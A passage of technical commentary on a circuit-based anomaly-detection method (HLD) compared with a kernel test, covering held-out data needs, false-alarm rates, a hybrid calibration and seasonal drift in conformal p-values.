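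Testing batches this way requires far more data. To test batches of 1,000 readings at the 5% level, the engineer needs at least 19 held-out batches, or 19,000 readings, but the motor dataset has only 2,660 held-out records from the healthy motor. A circuit can generate as many batches as necessary, and HLD doesn't need to generate any. The method is therefore most attractive when someone has the trained circuit but no ordinary data, which is the situation Bhumika K and colleagues assume.

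This assumption also affects their comparison, because the kernel test's false-alarm rate of 80.7% comes from comparing real batches with samples from an imperfect circuit. With real held-out data as the reference, a properly calibrated kernel test would keep its false-alarm rate near 5%. The results show that HLD tolerates a wrong model better than the kernel test does, but not that it would be the better choice for an engineer with held-out readings.

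Such an engineer could combine the two approaches by keeping the circuit's vectors but replacing μ_P with their average over the held-out data. The new batch and the held-out data then pass through the same circuit, so its errors affect both averages equally. The engineer would also need to estimate the covariance from real data and replace 1/T in the threshold with 1/T + 1/n, because both averages now vary. If there are as many held-out readings as batch readings, the threshold rises by a factor of √2. The test would miss some smaller shifts, but larger batches would no longer push its false-alarm rate towards 100%.

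A calibration holds only while ordinary conditions stay the same. If the grower sets aside readings only in winter, the conformal p-values of normal summer readings may be far too low. The engineer can correct the false-alarm rate by collecting new held-out readings, without retraining the circuit.
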